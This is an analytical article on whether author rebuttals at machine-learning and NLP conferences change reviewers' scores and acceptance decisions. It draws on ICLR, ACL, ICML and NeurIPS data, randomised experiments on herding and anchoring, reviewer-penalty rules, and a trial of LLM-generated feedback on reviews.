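Many of the papers whose mean score didn't change had been withdrawn, so ICLR couldn't accept them. Arbuzov and colleagues' figures imply that about 8,540 papers were not withdrawn, and that the mean didn't change for about 2,730 of these. ICLR accepted about 410 of those 2,730, or 15%, which is roughly double the 7.8% acceptance rate when withdrawn papers are included.

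Papers whose mean score rose also started higher, with an average first-round score of 5.21, compared with 4.30 for papers whose mean didn't move. By a rough estimate, these averages lie near the 65th and 33rd percentiles. ICLR accepted 37% of papers between the 60th and 70th percentiles and 7% of those between the 30th and 40th. So a large part of the gap reflects what reviewers thought of the papers before any author replied.

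Comparing papers with similar first-round scores doesn't show whether score increases lead to acceptance either. In 2023, ICLR accepted 45% of the papers with a first-round mean between 5.25 and 5.75. The accepted papers gained 0.69 points on average and the rejected ones 0.10. The higher scores may have led to acceptance, but reviewers keep talking to the area chair after the authors have left the discussion, and a reviewer who sees that a paper is heading for acceptance may raise a 5 to a 6 to match. The records don't show whether the score or the decision came first. The quality of the paper could also explain both, since it's easier to answer reviewers' criticisms of sound work.

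ACL accepted 49.8% of the papers on which at least one reviewer raised a score, 22.8% of those with no score changes and 7.2% of those on which a reviewer lowered one. Gao and colleagues concluded that score updates have a large impact on the decision. Dershowitz and Verma called this conclusion unwarranted in *Rebutting Rebuttals* (*Communications of the ACM*), arguing that reviewers often adjust their scores to fit the decision they expect.

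Comparing authors who reply with authors who don't runs into a similar difficulty. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when the authors had replied to the review and 2.7% when they hadn't. Arbuzov and colleagues take this comparison from Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*. The pattern was similar at ICLR 2022, where scores rose in 17.95% of cases overall but in only 2.8% of the 3,089 cases in which the authors hadn't answered the review (Junjie Huang and colleagues, 2023, *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?*).

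Authors choose whether to reply, and those with weak papers often don't. At ACL 2018, papers without a rebuttal had an average score of 2.4 out of 6, well below the overall average. Dershowitz and Verma compared papers in the same range of first-round scores and found no significant difference between those with and without a rebuttal in how often scores rose, fell or stayed the same. Only 348 papers had no rebuttal, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. But reviewers changed 8% of the scores on those papers, so a good deal of score change has other causes. At ICLR, Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers changed many scores, mostly upward, within an hour of the reviews' release, when hardly any author could have written a serious reply.

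Some score changes can be predicted from the text of the reviews. Louis and colleagues removed the scores from the ICLR reviews and had a language model guess each score from the text. Reviewers later raised their score 31.9% of the time when the text sounded more favourable than the score, and 8.3% of the time when it sounded less favourable.

Louis and colleagues then tried to predict which scores would move in 6,705 cases where authors and reviewers had engaged with each other. They measured success by the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen score that moved above one that didn't, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The initial reviews alone gave 0.747, and adding the exchange with the authors raised this to 0.804. So the exchange helps somewhat in predicting which scores move, but much less than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

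A clean measurement would require a conference to withhold the rebuttal from a random sample of papers, which authors would presumably hate.

### Does it matter when authors reply?

For ICLR 2025, Kargaran and colleagues grouped authors' first messages by day and checked how often the reviewer later raised the score. The discussion opened on 12 November 2024. Nearly a third of the first messages sent between 18 and 24 November preceded a higher score, a larger share than for messages sent in the first few days, near the deadline or after it. The ICLR 2024 results were similar, with some differences.

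This is weak evidence for waiting a week. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that very early replies may have been rushed or come from authors with very low scores, who had little chance in any case. Late replies may fail because reviewers have no time left to read them, or because the authors who reply late are more often disheartened or disorganised. Avoiding the last few days is sensible anyway. Reviewers were most active on 25 and 26 November, near the original deadline, and few people used the extra time when ICLR extended the discussion.

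### How many papers get in because of a rebuttal?

Dershowitz and Verma tried to count the papers that were accepted because of a rebuttal. They called a rebuttal "effective" if the conference accepted the paper, the original reviewers' mean score rose by at least 0.1, no reviewer lowered a score and no favourable late review arrived. They also required at least one reviewer's score to move further from the paper's first-round mean, because they attributed movement towards the mean to reviewers conforming with each other.

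Only 24 ACL papers met all these conditions, and eight or nine of them would probably have been accepted anyway, given their first-round scores. Dershowitz and Verma did the same for the 2020 and 2021 meetings of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. For CHI, they used the acceptance rate of all papers with the same first-round score to estimate how many of the papers would have been accepted anyway.

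| | Submissions | Accepted | Accepted thanks to a rebuttal (estimate) | Share of submissions | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 1,545 | 381 | about 15 | 1% | 4% |
| CHI 2020 | 3,125 | 760 | 115 | 3.7% | 15% |
| CHI 2021 | 2,844 | 749 | 103 | 3.6% | 14% |

They found one or two such papers at each of two much smaller conferences in 2022, neither of which had more than 70 submissions. They concluded that rebuttals make too little difference to justify the effort. CHI has since dropped rebuttals and lets authors revise and resubmit instead.

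These estimates are far below the one in five that Kargaran and colleagues give for ICLR partly because the denominators differ. Dershowitz and Verma report shares of all submissions, while one in five is a share of the top 30%, or 6% of all submissions. As a share of accepted papers, the CHI estimates are 14–15%. The ICLR figure is also an upper estimate, because it counts every change in the ranking as an effect of the rebuttal, whatever the actual cause.

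The CHI estimates are probably too low, because the baseline acceptance rates come from the same conference and already include papers accepted because of a rebuttal. The ACL estimate depends heavily on the definition of success. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites an earlier version of Dershowitz and Verma's analysis, in which the changes had probably affected the acceptance of 6.6% of papers.

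The condition about moving away from the mean matters most, since it alone removed 64 ACL papers. If a reviewer misreads a paper, gives it the lowest of the three scores, and raises that score to match the others after the authors explain the mistake, the rebuttal doesn't count as effective under this definition. Yet ACL had specifically asked authors to point out factual errors in their reviews.

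## Do reviewers change their scores because of the authors' arguments or because of the other reviewers?

Dershowitz and Verma assumed that reviewers who moved towards a paper's average were following their colleagues, so they left those reviewers out. Suppose four reviewers give an ICLR 2025 paper 3, 6, 6 and 6, and the first later raises the 3 to a 6. The scores would look the same whether the authors had pointed that reviewer to an experiment in the appendix that the review had called missing, or the reviewer had seen three colleagues lean towards acceptance and decided not to oppose them.

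There are three main explanations for what reviewers do with their scores after the first round, and they predict different things.

Persuasion means that the authors' reply changes the reviewer's view of the paper. Authors always argue in favor of their own paper, so persuasion should raise scores, mainly where the authors reply well. If reviewers learn something true about the paper from the replies, two committees working independently should agree more after the rebuttals than before.

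Conformity means that reviewers move towards their co-reviewers' scores whether or not anyone has given them a reason. It should pull unusually high scores down and unusually low scores up, even if the authors say nothing. It should also increase agreement within a committee without increasing agreement between separate committees.

Reviewers' attachment to their first scores weakens the influence of both the authors' arguments and the other reviewers. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people who start from an initial number to adjust it too little. A reviewer who gave a 3 because of a misunderstanding might go up only to 5 after the authors explain, even though they would have given a 6 had they understood the paper from the start.

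All three can operate at once, even in the same reviewer.

### What one raised score does

The table shows the example paper with its low score unchanged, partly raised and fully raised. The last column is the average difference between two reviewers' scores.

| Scores | Mean | Average distance between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 6, 6 | 5.25 | 1.5 |
| 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5.75 | 0.5 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | 0 |

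This is a typical amount of disagreement. Kargaran and colleagues found that two reviewers of an ICLR 2025 paper differed by about 1.46 points on average before the rebuttals and 1.33 points afterwards. In their data, the mean score was 6.26 for papers accepted as posters and 4.79 for rejected papers, so either change would move the example paper's mean from closer to the rejected average to closer to the poster average.

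Arbuzov and colleagues define a lone low review as a score at least two points below each of the others, when the others are within two points of one another. About 30% of the ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers that weren't withdrawn had one. In 2025, reviewers raised the lone low score on 49% of these papers. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers whose low score rose and 19% of the rest.

Like other comparisons of papers whose scores did and didn't rise, this one overstates the effect of a raised score. It is safer to compare papers using only what was known before anyone replied. For example, a paper with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6 has the same mean as one with 3, 6, 6 and 6. ICLR 2025 accepted 35% of papers with a single low review, and 29% of papers with the same first-round mean but no such review. So an author with one unhappy reviewer is slightly better off than an author with several lukewarm ones.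 This fits any of the explanations, since only one reviewer has to raise their score.

### What predicts a change

Gao and colleagues used the ACL 2018 data to compare how much the authors and the other reviewers influence a reviewer's score. They trained a model to predict whether each reviewer would raise, lower or keep the score. Its inputs were the scores from all the paper's reviewers and measurements of the authors' reply: its length, its similarity to the review, and how specific, polite and convincing its sentences were.

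They graded the predictions with macro-F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight so that the common one, "keep", doesn't dominate. Always predicting "keep" gave 0.301. Predictions from measurements of the reply alone got 0.336, those from the scores alone got 0.526, and those from everything together got 0.540. The most important single factor was the gap between the other reviewers' average and the reviewer's own score. Reviewers tended to move their scores toward the others' average.

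The authors' reply mattered more for borderline papers. Across all papers, no measurement of the reply had a weight above 0.2 in predicting a rise in score, compared with 1.04 for the gap between the reviewers' scores. Among papers with a first-round mean between 3 and 4.5 out of 6, three measurements had weights above 0.2: how specific the reply was (0.29), how convincing its least convincing sentence was (0.22), and how closely it matched the review (0.21). Reviewers apparently pay more attention to the reply when it could change the decision.

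The comparison understates the importance of the authors' arguments, though, because it measures them less accurately than the scores. The model used the exact scores, but only an estimate of how convincing each reply was, from software trained on arguments from web debate forums. Even when three people compared pairs of sentences, they agreed on the more convincing one only 64% of the time.

Nihar Shah pointed out that Gao and colleagues' term "peer pressure" was misleading, and Gao, Eger and colleagues agreed in *Additional Notes* that it covered two different things. A reviewer may feel pressure to match the other scores, or may learn something from what the other reviewers wrote. Area chairs also often ask reviewers who disagree to work towards a consensus. To separate these influences, *Additional Notes* suggests an experiment in which some reviewers see only their co-reviewers' scores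 and others see only the comments.

At ACL, reviewers moved their scores towards the average of the other reviewers' scores, but Gao and colleagues found no sign that the other reviewers' confidence mattered. This is slight evidence against the idea that reviewers learn from better-informed colleagues, because confident colleagues should then have had more influence. But stated confidence is only a rough guide to expertise.

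Kargaran and colleagues found a similar ranking of influences in ICLR data. They had a language model label the strategies that authors used in a sample of 4,000 papers, then predicted score changes from those labels and the first-round scores. The reviewer's own first score was the strongest predictor, followed by the average of the other reviewers' scores. Low scores are more likely to rise partly because they have more room to. Giving evidence was associated with higher scores (a weight of 0.23) and vague defences with unchanged ones. But simply agreeing or disagreeing without an argument was also associated with higher scores (0.19). This is unlikely to persuade reviewers almost as well as evidence does, so the labels probably capture the quality of an argument only loosely.

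Adding the exchange between authors and reviewers improved Louis and colleagues' predictions of score changes only from 0.747 to 0.804 (where 1 is perfect). They also had a language model list 44 features of these exchanges, then tested which ones predicted score changes in a different year and with a different language model. Twenty-three did, and most of these describe ways a rebuttal fails. The study is therefore a more reliable guide to what authors should avoid than to what will persuade reviewers.

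Authors' arguments could still matter a lot, even though adding the exchange gives only a small gain. Some reviews contain a specific, answerable complaint, such as a missing comparison, and others say that the idea isn't interesting. A model given the first kind of review can predict that the score will rise, even if it rises only because the authors supply the comparison.

It is also unclear whether longer replies cause reviewers to raise their scores. According to *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?*, reviewers at ICLR 2022 raised 36% of scores when the authors wrote long replies and 9% when they wrote shorter ones. Long replies may be more persuasive, but authors also write more to reviewers who keep asking questions.

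*How Effective is Your Rebuttal?*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on causality in science, tries to infer causes from ICLR's review records. It treats the qualities of a rebuttal as hidden variables and uses scores for traits such as openness, clarity and directness to help identify them. It proves that these variables can be recovered from the data under certain assumptions, and it reports that different rebuttal strategies affect different review criteria. These conclusions depend on the assumptions, which are hard to test with ICLR's records. Every ICLR reviewer can see the other reviews, so there is no comparison group that saw only the authors' responses.

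### Low scores rise, but high scores stay

The direction of the changes tells more than the regressions do. Arbuzov and colleagues sorted ICLR 2025 scores by how far each one lay from the average of the paper's other first-round scores, and counted how many reviewers later raised or lowered them:

| First-round score, compared with the paper's other reviews | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points below | 51% | 0.6% |
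| About 2 below | 43% | 0.5% |
| About 1 below | 40% | 0.8% |
| Level | 35% | 1.1% |
| About 1 above | 22% | 1.6% |
| About 2 above | 10% | 2.7% |
| At least 2.5 above | 1.5% | 5.1% |

(The table leaves out withdrawn papers and papers with fewer than three reviews.)

Conformity can explain why the share of raised scores falls steadily from the top row to the bottom, but not the whole table. If reviewers only moved towards each other, they should lower unusually high scores about as often as they raise unusually low ones, but they raised 51% of the low ones and lowered 5% of the high ones. Reviewers whose score already matched the others also raised it 35% of the time, even though they had no gap to close.

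Some of that 35% could still be conformity. If two co-reviewers raise their scores in the first week, a reviewer who started level with them is now below them. High scores also have little room to rise, which partly explains the tiny share in the last row. And a reviewer may find it awkward to lower a score while the authors are reading, even if the other reviews have raised real doubts. But something besides the co-reviewers' first scores is clearly pushing ICLR scores up.

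Reviewers raised their scores ten times as often when the authors had replied, which is hard to explain if reviewers respond only to each other. But many papers without a reply got low scores from every reviewer, so no reviewer had higher scores to move towards. The burst of score changes within an hour of the reviews' release also suggests that reviewers influence each other, since they could already see each other's scores.

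At ICML 2020, authors could not join the discussion after their response, and the average score in the sample of borderline papers described below rose by only 0.01 points on a six-point scale. Rises and falls had similarly cancelled out at ACL 2018. These conferences differ from ICLR in other ways too, so the comparison suggests, at best, that scores rise more when authors can keep replying. It also can't show whether authors convince reviewers or wear them down.

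### Experiments on reviewers' influence on each other

A few randomised experiments avoid the problem that good papers attract both good arguments and raised scores. In the most direct test of conformity that the literature on rebuttals cites, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers scores from made-up reviewers. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* reports that 47% of the reviewers then changed their scores. No authors were involved, so these changes can't have come from a rebuttal.

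Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for herding, a narrower form of influence in which a group of reviewers follows whoever speaks first. They ran the test during the real selection of papers at ICML 2020, where reviewers first wrote their reviews independently, then read the authors' response and the other reviews, and then discussed the paper privately.

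The trial covered 1,544 papers with middling scores and some disagreement among reviewers. For 755 of them, chosen at random, the organisers asked the reviewer who had given the highest first-round score to open the discussion and later asked the reviewer who had given the lowest to join in. For the other 789 they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers for every paper so that the same kinds of people would take part in each group and only the order would differ. The reviewer asked to open got a two-day head start, and neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the experiment.

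Not everyone did as asked, but the most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the positive group and 9% in the negative group. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first-round score of the reviewers who spoke first averaged 4.03 in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group. If reviewers followed the first speaker, ICML should have accepted more papers from the positive group.

The conference accepted 21% of the papers where a positive reviewer spoke first, compared with 25% of those where a negative reviewer did. Herding would have produced a difference in the opposite direction, and this one could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points in favour of the negative group to 1 point in favour of the positive group, so a large advantage for papers with a positive first speaker is very unlikely. Stelmakh and colleagues found nearly the same result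 among 937 papers with sharper disagreement (21% and 26%).

The reviewers' scores did move closer together, with the standard deviation of a paper's scores falling from about 1.1 to about 0.9 in both groups. Reviewers who started out positive lowered their scores by 0.10 points on average, and those who started out negative raised theirs by 0.20, while the average over all of a paper's reviewers hardly changed.

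This trial tested whether it matters who opens the discussion, so it doesn't contradict the regressions. Each reviewer could already read all the scores before the discussion opened, so any pressure from those scores had already begun in both groups. The result means area chairs can ask any reviewer to start a discussion without changing the outcome much, but it doesn't show that reviewers make up their minds independently.

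The trial also had two limits that Stelmakh and colleagues point out. It compared only the two most extreme choices of who opens the discussion, so it didn't test starting with a reviewer in the middle. They also had to guess from the first-round scores which papers were borderline. Area chairs later classed 30% of the papers in the trial as borderline, compared with 18% of the rest, so the guesses were better than random but often wrong.

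### An experiment on first scores

Authors often complain that reviewers acknowledge a good answer but don't change their scores. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* describes an experiment testing whether this happens because reviewers are attached to their first score. In a real conference, nobody knows how good a rebuttal was or how much it should have changed the score, so the researchers created a situation in which they knew both.

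Each of 108 computer science researchers, most of them PhD students, reviewed the same invented paper during a half-hour video call. The paper described a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. Its main result was an animated figure that showed the tool improving an outcome from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. Half of the participants saw the working animation, and the other half saw it frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was only 0.02 points.

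After the second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to notice a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and invited them to revise their reviews. The participants believed the study was about animated figures. Because the authors hadn't caused the fault, the participants had no reason to mark the paper down for carelessness, as a real reviewer might when authors fix a mistake.

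If people are attached to their first scores, their revised scores should stay below those of participants who saw the working figure from the start.

| Average score | First score, frozen figure | Revised score, working figure | Score from those who saw the working figure from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised Evaluation scores, which rate how well the evidence supports the conclusions, matched those of the group with the working figure. The revised overall scores closed about three quarters of the gap, and the remaining 0.13 points are well within the margin of error. If one participant is picked at random from each group, the probability that the one with the working figure gave the higher overall score is 0.50, counting ties as half, which is the same as chance.

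The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than they had expected from ICLR 2022 data. Among less confident participants, the 13 who revised their reviews ended about half a point below the 13 in the other group. That might mean that unsure reviewers stick to their first scores more, but with so few people it could also be chance.

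Only 15 of the 54 participants (28%) changed their overall score after the paper's main result improved twentyfold, which is close to the share of scores that change at ICLR. Yet the scores of all 54, taken together, ended up about where they should have been. Many participants had presumably judged the paper on other grounds, such as originality, and one better result wasn't enough to raise their score to the next whole number. An unchanged score after a good rebuttal is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer was stubborn.

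Real reviewers may be more stubborn than these participants, who had no colleagues or area chair reading their reviews and nobody arguing with them. A reviewer who has criticised a paper in writing may want to defend that position in front of others. The experiment tested only whether people become attached to a score because they picked it, and it found no evidence that they do.

The experiments and the ICLR data are consistent with both explanations. Reviewers respond to each other's scores, as the invented scores show most clearly. But mutual influence alone would lower many high scores as well as raise low ones. High scores rarely fall at ICLR, so the authors are probably responsible for a good part of the rise. No one has measured how much of their influence comes from good arguments.

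### Does more agreement mean better selection?

Among ICLR 2025 papers that reached a decision, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 in the first round to 0.33 at the end. This is an improvement only if the final scores also agree more with those that reviewers outside the discussion would give.

Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between reviewers in different pairs.

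The same test can be run in machine learning with the two committees from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the correlation between the committees' mean scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during the rebuttals and discussion. Under Arbuzov and colleagues' noise model, a conference with four reviewers per paper could get the same increase by raising that number to 4.2.

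That is little benefit for weeks of work by authors and reviewers, if the aim is to choose papers more consistently. The comparison may understate the benefit a little because authors put uneven effort into answering the two committees. Rebuttals may also be worthwhile for other reasons, such as improving the papers.

Arbuzov and colleagues tested what would happen to ICLR's accepted list if reviewers moved their scores without learning anything. They again simulated a conference in which each paper has a known quality and the first-round scores are as noisy as ICLR's. For each simulated score, they randomly picked a real ICLR review with the same first score and about the same distance from the other reviewers' scores. They then copied that reviewer's score change, if any, such as a move from 3 to 5.

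This replay reproduced the lopsided pattern of changes but removed any link between a change and the paper's merits. The simulated conference then accepted the 32% of papers with the highest mean scores, once using the first-round scores and once using the new ones. With the 2025 data, reviewers' agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of accepted papers that were truly in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. With the 2024 data, that share fell from 62.8% to 59.6%.

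About a fifth of the list changed each year. In 2025, 49.5% of the papers that dropped off belonged on it, compared with 32.5% of the papers that replaced them. Since 32% of all papers belong on the list by definition, the replacements were about as likely to belong as papers picked at random.

The example paper, with a mean of 5.25, helps to explain the loss. A paper with scores of 5, 5, 6 and 6 has a higher mean, 5.5, and in the model is more likely to be the better paper. But if the example paper's lone critic goes from 3 to 6, its mean rises to 6.0 and it overtakes the other paper. The replay often raises low scores like this, but it almost never lowers the 8 of a paper with 8, 5, 5 and 5. It therefore discards many unusually low scores and keeps the unusually high ones, although in the model both are equally informative. It also adds luck, because only some of the low scores rise, and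 which ones do has nothing to do with the paper.

The replay assumes that reviewers learn nothing from rebuttals, so it can't show that real rebuttals make ICLR's selection worse. A lone low score may come from a reviewer who misread the paper, and raising it would then correct an error. Two results suggest that the replay leaves out something that happens at the real conference. Real agreement rose to 0.33, and the replay accounts for only about three fifths of that gain. Real rebuttals also replaced more of the score-based top 32% than the replay did, 26% compared with 21% in 2025.

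The missing part probably comes from several reviewers of one paper moving together, which the replay can't produce because it changes each score separately. In the real data, the variance among reviewers of the same paper fell only modestly, from 2.12 to 1.81, while the variance between papers more than doubled, from 0.37 to 0.90. Several reviewers may have found the same rebuttal convincing. They may also have followed each other, or noticed that the area chair was leaning towards acceptance.

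NeurIPS 2021 is some evidence that real discussions do less harm than the replay did. If reviewers there had changed their scores as blindly and as often as in the replay, the two committees should have agreed less afterwards, but they agreed very slightly more. Either the reviewers learned enough to offset the harm, or they changed too few scores for it to show.

A conference could separate the two influences by hiding each reviewer's review from the others. Gao and colleagues proposed that reviewers see only the authors' reply when they update their scores, and that only the area chair read all the reviews. If a conference did this for a random half of its papers, the score changes in that half would show the effect of the authors' replies alone. Sending some of those papers to a second committee would show whether the changes make the selection more consistent.

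## What happens when reviewers do not answer the authors?

A rebuttal can only persuade a reviewer who reads it, and many reviewers never return to the discussion. Kargaran and colleagues recorded how often authors and reviewers took part once the reviews were out:

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that authors replied to | 79.7% | 73.1% |
| Reviews whose reviewer joined the discussion | 39.6% | 50.5% |
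| – where the score later rose | 80.7% | 86.9% |
| – where the score later fell | 50.7% | 66.4% |
| – where the score stayed the same | 30.7% | 39.1% |

The first row matters because reviewers can only answer rebuttals that authors wrote. If reviewers joined the discussion only where the authors had replied, they answered 50% of rebuttals in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The true rates are a little lower if some reviewers wrote to authors who never replied. Reviewers therefore left at least half of rebuttals unanswered in 2024 and at least three in ten in 2025.

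Reviewers became more responsive even though the number of papers grew by 58% that year. Some of the gain may come from authors being more selective about when to reply. They left more of their reviews unanswered in 2025, presumably those of their weakest papers, and reviewers are more likely to answer a rebuttal for a paper that might be accepted. We can't tell from ICLR 2026 whether the trend continued, because the security incident froze its discussion partway through.

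### What a silent reviewer costs

OpenReview keeps a rating until the reviewer changes it, so if a reviewer never returns, the first-round score becomes the final score. The 2025 figures imply that reviewers raised 40% of their scores when they replied to the authors and 6% when they didn't. That 6% is about 1,400 scores, so some reviewers who didn't reply had evidently read something that changed their minds.

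In the worst case, silence caused the whole difference of 34 percentage points in how often reviewers raised their scores. Raised scores went up by 1.7 points on average, so a silent reviewer would lower the expected mean score of a paper with four reviews by about 0.14 points. Any one paper would have roughly a one in three chance of missing out on 0.4 points and would otherwise lose nothing.

A reviewer's silence probably hurts a paper less than the correlation suggests, because much of the correlation has other causes. Reviewers who have already decided to raise a score often post a message to tell the authors. Reviewers also have little reason to write about papers they consider settled. Authors had already withdrawn some of those papers, and a reviewer who gave a paper an 8 and had no questions may have nothing to add. Reviewers who do reply often keep their scores, as they did in 58%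 of the reviews they discussed in 2025.

A reviewer who replies to defend a low score might hurt a paper's chances more than one who never answers. According to the ICML 2025 FAQ for authors, area chairs should take a missing acknowledgement as a sign that the reviewer hadn't read the rebuttal, and should consider giving that review less weight. A low score that the area chair discounts is better for the authors than the same score backed by new objections.

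None of this helps an author whose only negative reviewer misread the paper and never opened a convincing correction. Such cases exist, but it is hard to tell from the averages how common they are. A conference could find out by sending personal reminders to a random half of the reviewers who haven't replied, then comparing how often the two groups' papers are accepted.

### Answers or clicks?

ICML has gone furthest in requiring a response. Its 2026 instructions gave reviewers from 24 March to 3 April to acknowledge the authors' rebuttal. According to one author's blog post, *ICML 2026 Submission Experience*, reviewers had to choose one of three statements: the concerns are fully resolved, they are partly resolved and there are follow-up questions, or they are partly resolved and the rest can't easily be fixed. The authors could then reply once more. Finally, each reviewer had to justify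 the final score in writing and say whether the rebuttal had dealt with the main concerns. This text went to both the authors and the area chair.

The previous year's rule, at ICML 2025, was easier to satisfy because reviewers could acknowledge a rebuttal with a click. A forum post, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, retells the story of an author with three papers and ten reviewers. At the time of the post, all ten had acknowledged the rebuttals, but none had replied or changed a score. The story is second-hand, and the person telling it had a grievance and wrote before the discussion had ended. Still, it illustrates a problem with the rule. A missing acknowledgement was the area chair's signal to discount a review, so a reviewer who clicks without reading the rebuttal removes that signal and leaves the area chair worse informed than if the button didn't exist.

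The written justification is harder to fake, and the area chair can check it against the rebuttal. ICML hasn't published figures on how many reviewers wrote a genuine one. The closest evidence comes from NeurIPS 2025, where some reviewers raised their scores just to end the discussion. This suggests that pressure to respond can make scores less informative.

### Punishing negligent reviewers

Most conferences now also threaten reviewers with penalties on their own papers. This works because conferences increasingly require authors to review, a practice they call reciprocal reviewing. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the main computer vision meeting, required all its authors to review in 2025. It explained that the year before, it had about 9,000 reviewers and more than 30,000 authors.

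| Conference | What the rule covers | Penalty | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | Missing or "highly irresponsible" reviews | Chairs may reject the reviewer's papers | 19 papers |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Late reviews | Reviewer and co-authors can't see their own papers' reviews | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Grossly negligent reviews | Chairs may reject the reviewer's papers | 11 papers |
| ICML 2026 | Neglect of duties, including failure to communicate in time | Chairs may reject all the reviewer's papers | – |
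| ICLR 2027 | Reviews unfinished when the rebuttal stage begins | Chairs may reject the reviewer's papers | – |

(The ICLR penalty applies to authors with three or more submissions.)

CVPR told its area chairs to use the "highly irresponsible" flag sparingly. The flag covers one-sentence reviews, reviews written by a language model, and reviews that have nothing to do with the paper or miss a large part of it, but not honest misunderstandings or unusual opinions. CVPR kept the penalty for 2026.

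NeurIPS borrowed this penalty from CVPR and the other from KDD, a data-mining conference. As Koniusz, Chen and colleagues explain in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, reviewers who miss the deadline lose access to the reviews of their own papers for up to the first five days of the rebuttal period, which can leave only two days to write a reply. Their co-authors lose access too, even if they have done all their own reviewing. Rejecting a paper for what one of its authors did also penalizes co-authors who did nothing wrong. One argument for the rule is that co-authors are best placed to nag a late reviewer.

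Eleven rejections are few for a conference with 20,518 reviewers, so any benefit must come from the threat of rejection. The NeurIPS chairs don't say in their report whether reviews arrived earlier or improved.

These rules do little about silence. Only ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* counts it as neglect, listing failure to communicate in a timely manner among its examples. The others punish people for late, missing or terrible reviews. The ICLR 2027 deadline falls when the rebuttals begin, so a reviewer who submits six adequate reviews on time and never logs in again has met the requirement. The requirement may also make silence more common, because an author with three submissions and three reviews for each has nine replies to write in the same two weeks as they are expected to answer rebuttals on the six papers they reviewed.

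Language-processing conferences have a similar system through a shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which takes submissions in regular cycles. Its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) requires every author to register as a reviewer or area chair unless they already hold a more senior role. The service blocks people who are unresponsive and late from seeing their own papers' reviews, and may bar them from the next cycle.

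### An experiment with automated feedback

Another approach is to improve the reviews, on the theory that authors can answer a precise complaint better than a vague one and that reviewers are more likely to respond to a good answer. ICLR 2025 tested this in a randomised trial, which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. No reviews would get feedback in the first group, half of each paper's reviews would in the second, and all of them would in the third. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review chosen for feedback, a system built on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the review and the paper, looking for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted suggestions,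 a third merged them, a fourth removed anything wrong or nitpicky, and a fifth formatted the result. The system posted the suggestions only if they passed automatic checks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

Of the 22,467 reviews in the feedback group, 18,946 received suggestions. The program rated most of the rest as already good enough. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the program's effect because it leaves out the feedback-group reviews that received no suggestions. Across the whole feedback group, reviewers revised at least 22.4%, still more than twice the control rate.

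Thakkar and colleagues also asked two AI researchers to compare 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample contained only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result applies to reviewers who take most of the advice. Overall, reviewers adopted 17.7% of the suggestions.

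The effects on the rest of the process were much smaller:

| | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed at least one score during the rebuttal period | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

(For acceptance, the feedback group is every paper with at least one review selected for feedback.)

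Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer messages as a sign of greater engagement. Because the trial was randomised, the feedback probably caused the increase in length. But the increase was only six words per reviewer, and length is a poor measure of whether reviewers listened. They don't report whether feedback made reviewers more likely to reply at all, which is what an author who got no reply would want to know. The difference in acceptance rates is not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the margin of error is nearly two percentage points, so the results are compatible with both no effect and a gain of about three points.

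The program also rarely dealt with reviewers' misreadings of the paper, the errors that matter most in a rebuttal. To avoid false accusations, it could point out a misreading only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it, so nearly all its advice was about being more specific. It used a model from June 2024, and today's much stronger models could probably catch more misreadings before the authors saw the reviews, so that correcting them would not depend on the reviewer returning to answer the rebuttal.

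### Rating, rewarding and paying reviewers

Reviewers work for free and mostly anonymously, so they gain little by being careful. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) proposes letting authors rate their reviewers. The obvious problem is that authors could use the ratings to take revenge for negative reviews. When NeurIPS asked people to rate reviews in 2022, authors found reviews more helpful if the reviews recommended acceptance. Raters also preferred longer reviews to shorter ones with the same information.

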